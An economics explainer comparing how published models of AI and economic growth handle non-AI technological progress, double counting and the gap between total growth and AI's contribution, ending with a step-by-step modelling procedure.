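A modeller can hold non-AI technology fixed, let it grow at its historical rate, let AI output raise it, or give it its own research sector. The last three options add the progress that a model with fixed technology omits. A modeller can also give mental and physical tasks separate technologies. This adds omitted requirements rather than omitted progress, so the modeller may need to combine it with one of the other options.

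### Holding it fixed

Holding non-AI technology fixed requires no data and keeps the equations easy to solve, but it doesn't correct either error. Epoch AI chose this approach for GATE largely because of those two advantages.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines take over ever more demanding tasks, and in the main scenario they can do everything after 20 years. The economy then settles at growth of 18% a year, which follows from the formula

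long-run growth = (A − ρ − δ) / η

Here ρ is people's impatience (0.04), δ is depreciation (0.1), η is 2, and A is TFP, fixed at 0.5. The headline growth rate therefore depends directly on the value chosen for A. If A were 0.4, growth would be 13%. If A rose by 1% a year after full automation, consumption would be growing by 20.6% a year after one decade and by 26.7% a year after three decades.

Korinek and Suh's main model also omits requirements for specific kinds of capital, because any unit of capital can do any automated task. In an extension, they tie each machine to one task, so computing power stays scarce until people have built enough of it.

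Holding non-AI technology fixed does less harm in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024), because the paper estimates only what AI adds. It calculates the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists the inputs: AI could help with 20% of tasks, firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, and automation would cut labour costs on those tasks by 27%. With labour at about 57% of costs, TFP rises by 0.71% over the decade. Acemoglu later lowered this estimate to 0.66%.

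The 23% figure roughly accounts for requirements, since it excludes tasks that would be unprofitable to automate. But Acemoglu deliberately leaves out new science, on the grounds that its benefits may take more than ten years to arrive. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about the paper, objects that the result would mislead readers if large gains came in years 10 to 15. It also asks how "new science" differs from TFP in an economic model.

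The exclusion matters even within the ten years. Suppose AI raised research effort outside AI by 10%, with returns to research of one third and normal TFP growth of 1.5% a year. TFP would be 0.7% to 1.2% higher after a decade, depending on how much the added researchers duplicate one another's work. That is at least as large as Acemoglu's whole estimate.

### Letting it grow at the historical rate

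The next simplest choice is to let A rise by a constant percentage each year. This includes the progress people would have made without AI, but not any progress that AI causes. Trammell and Korinek make this choice in their example with a fixed supply of land, where automation turns slow technological progress into rapid growth.

The modeller needs only one number, the growth rate of non-AI technology, but a good estimate is hard to find because published TFP growth includes software, computers and past automation. The model also becomes a little harder to solve. Many methods work backwards from a distant future in which growth is constant, and no such future exists if A keeps rising after full automation. The modeller then has to choose an end date and check that moving it doesn't change the results.

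### Letting AI output raise it

DICE is a model that economists use to weigh the cost of cutting carbon emissions against the damage from warming. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Huiying Ye, Richard Tol and Fangzhi Wang add an AI industry to it and call the result DICE-AI. Their equation for general productivity is

growth rate of A = g_base + θ × (AI output − AI output already in DICE) × A^(−β)

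The first term, g_base, is the TFP growth that DICE already assumes. The spillover parameter, θ, sets how much additional AI output speeds up progress. The last factor represents discoveries getting harder to find as technology advances. Davidson and colleagues use a β of 3.1 for the whole economy. At that value, each time A doubles, the same additional AI output adds about a ninth as much to growth. If A rises by 1% a year, that additional output has to grow by 3.1% a year to keep contributing the same amount.

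The subtraction inside the brackets prevents double counting, because DICE's growth forecast already includes some AI. To find out how much, Ye and colleagues held AI investment at its observed share of output and adjusted productivity until DICE-AI reproduced DICE's output up to 2100. They then let the model determine AI investment. A separate equation represents automation by letting AI raise capital's share of income.

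In Ye and colleagues' modest scenario, income per person grows by about 2.1% a year. In their ambitious one, it grows by 4.1% in 2100, compared with 1.8% in DICE without AI. These figures are closer to assumptions than findings, because nobody has measured θ. For the modest scenario, they chose parameters to match published estimates. For the ambitious one, they used the factors by which growth rose in three industrial revolutions (2.5, 2.24 and 2.08). Multiplying 1.8% by their average gives 4.1%.

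A spillover parameter adds back some of the progress that AI causes, and it takes little extra computation as long as the feedback stays weak. The feedback stays weak in DICE-AI partly because producing AI output takes human workers as well as capital, so adding computers brings diminishing returns. The parameter still doesn't account for what AI requires. For example, energy use in DICE-AI raises emissions, but a shortage of power stations never limits how much AI can do.

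### Giving it a research sector

A modeller can replace θ with a research sector, as Davidson and colleagues do, to represent the work that produces discoveries. The modeller then specifies how much research people do, the returns to research, and the share of research tasks that AI does. No published figure exists for that share.

The model is also difficult to compute, because output can become infinite. In another extension, Korinek and Suh add a research sector and stop the simulation at year ten, shortly before that happens. A modeller could instead cap technology, as Epoch AI did for chips and software, but would then have to show how much the results depend on the cap.

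### Separating mental from physical tasks

The modelling choices described so far let AI do physical work as soon as it is intelligent enough. A modeller can avoid this by giving physical tasks separate tools that improve at their own rate. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* separates machines from the thinking that directs them, but it combines robots and ordinary equipment into a single stock, so it can't represent a shortage of robots alone.

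Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, splits the tasks themselves. AI does the mental tasks and people do the physical ones, and the growth rate is

(1 − b) × growth of computing power + b × (growth of the workforce + growth of workers' productivity)

where b is the weight on physical tasks. In Bara's example b is one half, the workforce is constant and computing power grows by 20% a year. If workers' tools don't improve, output grows by 10% a year, and if the tools make workers 1% more productive every year, it grows by 10.5%.

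This result depends on an elasticity of substitution of one between the two kinds of task. With any lower elasticity, growth would eventually fall to 1%, the pace of the physical tasks. Splitting tasks therefore corrects little unless the modeller also chooses a realistic elasticity, and nobody has a good measurement of the elasticity between mental and physical work.

Bara also assumes that physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as mental work. Machines take over the mental tasks after 11.5 years and the physical ones after 92. The dates mean little because the example has only about half a million full-time workers, but the 81-year gap depends only on that ratio and the growth of computing power. If computing power doubled every ten months, as the total in Nvidia's chips has been doing, the gap would shrink to 19 years. Even then, the model would account only for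 computing power, when the shortage might be of motors and grippers. Bara's alternative is to assume that some physical tasks can never be automated, which rules out progress in robots altogether.

A fuller version would include a stock of robots, the cost of building them and the rate at which they improve. But there is little data on these, and every additional stock gives the planner another investment decision to make each year.

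The table shows where published models fall on this scale. Jones and Tonetti combine two of the choices, because new ideas in their model improve machines and people at different rates in each task.

| Model | Non-AI technology | Does AI improve it? | What AI needs for physical work | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Left out, since the model estimates only what AI adds | No | Enough savings to make automation pay | TFP 0.66% higher after ten years |
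| Korinek and Suh, main model | Fixed | No | Any kind of capital | Total growth of 18% a year after full automation |
| *GATE* | Fixed | No | Computing power | Total growth of 23% in 2027 |
| Trammell and Korinek, land example | Constant growth | No | Capital and land | Long-run growth more than ten times as fast |
| DICE-AI | Growth as in DICE, plus a spillover | Yes | Nothing specific | Growth per person of 2.1% or 4.1% a year, against 1.8% without AI |
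| Korinek and Suh, research extension | Research sector | Yes | Any kind of capital | Infinite output soon after year ten |
| Davidson and colleagues | Research sector | Yes | Nothing specific | Hyperbolic growth if AI does 13% of tasks in every sector |
| Jones and Tonetti | Separate for machines and people in each task | Yes | Machines that outdo people at each task | Income 13% above trend in 2060 (slower version) |
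| Bara | Constant growth in physical work | No | Much more computing power | Labour keeps half of income until machines can do physical work |

### Counting the same progress twice

A model that already includes improvements in AI software and chips should not add all of historical TFP growth on top. In US private business outside farming, output per hour grew by 2% a year between 2017 and 2024, and TFP grew by 0.9%. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) estimates that making and using software accounted for half of the growth in output per hour, and that making software alone accounted for 0.6 percentage points.

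If those 0.6 points are all TFP, only about 0.3 points a year came from everything else. But most software in those years was not AI, and better accounting programs count as non-AI technology. Adding 0.9% to a model of AI would therefore count some AI progress twice, while adding 0.3% would leave out progress in non-AI software. A modeller who can't separate the two kinds of software should try both values. The modeller also has to subtract progress in AI chips. Using the 2% growth in output per hour would be worse, because output per hour also rises when people have more machines, which a growth model already counts.

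Automation can cause the same problem. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. With an elasticity of one half, that alone produces growth of 2% a year, about the historical rate. Adding TFP growth of 1% a year would raise growth to at least 3%, and the scenario would no longer match the historical rate.

### Adding progress without its requirements

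Korinek and Suh's extensions also show why a modeller should not correct only one error. Growth eventually stops when they add a fixed supply of minerals that receives 10% of income, but output becomes infinite when they automate research instead. They expect both forces to operate, but leave it to others to model them together.

The result of combining the two depends on the elasticity of substitution between minerals and everything else. If it is one, full automation still makes output infinite whenever the returns to research exceed the minerals' share of income, and returns of one third are well above a share of 10%. If it is below one, machines cannot make up for scarce minerals, and output becomes infinite only if the returns exceed one. With returns of one third, growth would gradually fade. A modeller who added only automated research would forecast infinite output in both cases.

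Minerals are not a technology, but the same arithmetic applies to any input that AI needs and that grows too slowly, such as electricity. The opposite mistake is to include a required input but hold it at today's level. For example, a model in which AI needs robots, but robots never get better or cheaper, will project too little growth.

### Comparing totals with additions

In Cunningham's draft table of forecasts, a column headed "Annual Excess Growth" gives 30% for GATE, 18% for Korinek and Suh, and 0.07% for Acemoglu. The first two figures measure total growth, while Acemoglu's measures what AI adds to TFP.

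Both forecasts are easy to convert into the growth that AI adds. Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual growth is 2%, so AI adds 16 points. Acemoglu's figure becomes about 0.12 points of output growth once we include the extra investment in machines that higher TFP makes worthwhile. The gap is still enormous, and much of it arises because Korinek and Suh describe an economy after full automation, while Acemoglu describes the next ten years.

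Confusing total growth with AI's contribution to it distorts modest forecasts far more than high ones. In DICE-AI's modest scenario, total growth is 2.1%, of which AI adds only 0.3 percentage points, so reporting the total as AI's contribution would exaggerate its effect sevenfold.

Forecasts of the level of output cause similar confusion. Coey cites a result from Jones and Tonetti's January draft that output will be 4% higher by 2040. That adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth from 2026 to 2040.

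GATE raises a further problem because it has almost no growth without AI. Subtracting the model's long-run rate of 0.25% from its 30% attributes nearly all growth to AI, including the roughly 3% that the world economy already achieves.

### When a modeller can leave it out

Modellers can defend holding non-AI technology fixed because progress of 1% a year is small compared with projected growth of 20%, and because the mechanism is easier to see in a simple model.

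Omitting non-AI progress makes little difference over a few years if a model projects very fast growth. If an economy grows by 20% a year, an extra percentage point of annual growth raises output by only 2.5% after three years. But in DICE-AI's modest scenario, non-AI progress contributes far more than AI from the start, so a forecast of total growth that left it out would be useless.

The error from leaving out non-AI progress grows over time, at a pace that depends on the elasticity. Suppose half of an economy's tasks use AI and improve by 20% a year, while the other tasks improve by 1% a year. The table shows when a model that holds the non-AI tasks fixed begins to understate the growth rate by a tenth, and when it understates it by half. The last row uses Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, with A rising by 1% a year, and the growth rate there is that of consumption.

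| Elasticity between the two kinds of task | Years until the model misses a tenth of growth | Years until it misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 23 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 136 |
| 1 | Never | Never |
| Full automation | 8 | 55 |

The defence holds for roughly five years at GATE's elasticity of about 0.6, but fails almost immediately at Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3. It is strongest when the elasticity is close to one and people still do some of the work. Even then, the table leaves out the extra machines that people buy as they get richer, which make the omission larger over several decades. The defence therefore works for projections of the 2050s only in a narrow range of cases.

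Leaving out non-AI technology is easier to justify when a modeller wants to estimate only AI's contribution to growth, at least when slow tasks limit output. The omission then lowers growth with and without AI by similar amounts, so the difference between them changes little.

Simplicity is a good reason to leave something out of a model as long as the conclusion does not depend on the omission. Korinek and Suh held technology (A) fixed to isolate the effects of automation on wages, and their result that full automation makes wages collapse is easy to follow. But in their fully automated economy the wage equals A, so after falling from 1.4 to 0.5 it never rises again. If A grew by 1% a year, wages would regain their old level after about a century, and when AI does research too, they rise without limit. Holding technology fixed therefore causes the permanent stagnation but not the collapse.

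### A procedure

1. Decide which technologies count as AI, then choose the date and the quantity to forecast. For AI's contribution over the next three years, a model with fixed non-AI technology may be enough.
2. Build a run without AI that reproduces past growth. Remove AI software, AI chips and any automation that the model already includes from the TFP figure, and try values from about 0.3% to 1% a year.
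3. Add three switches, for steady progress outside AI, for AI's help with other research, and for the equipment AI needs to do physical work. Run all eight combinations, because the effects don't simply add up. When Ye and colleagues let AI only speed up innovation, the best share of output to invest in AI fell over time. When AI only automated tasks, that share generally rose, and with both effects it fell and then rose.
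4. Vary the elasticity between mental and physical tasks first, using at least 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Then vary the share of work that is physical (half to three quarters), the returns to general research (0.15 to 0.6), the share of research tasks AI does, and how fast people can build robots and power stations.
5. For each date, report total growth, growth in the matching run without AI, and the difference between them. State whether each figure is a growth rate or a level, whether it is per person, and whether it refers to output or TFP.
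6. List the runs in which output became infinite or technology reached a cap, and say which switches change the main conclusion.
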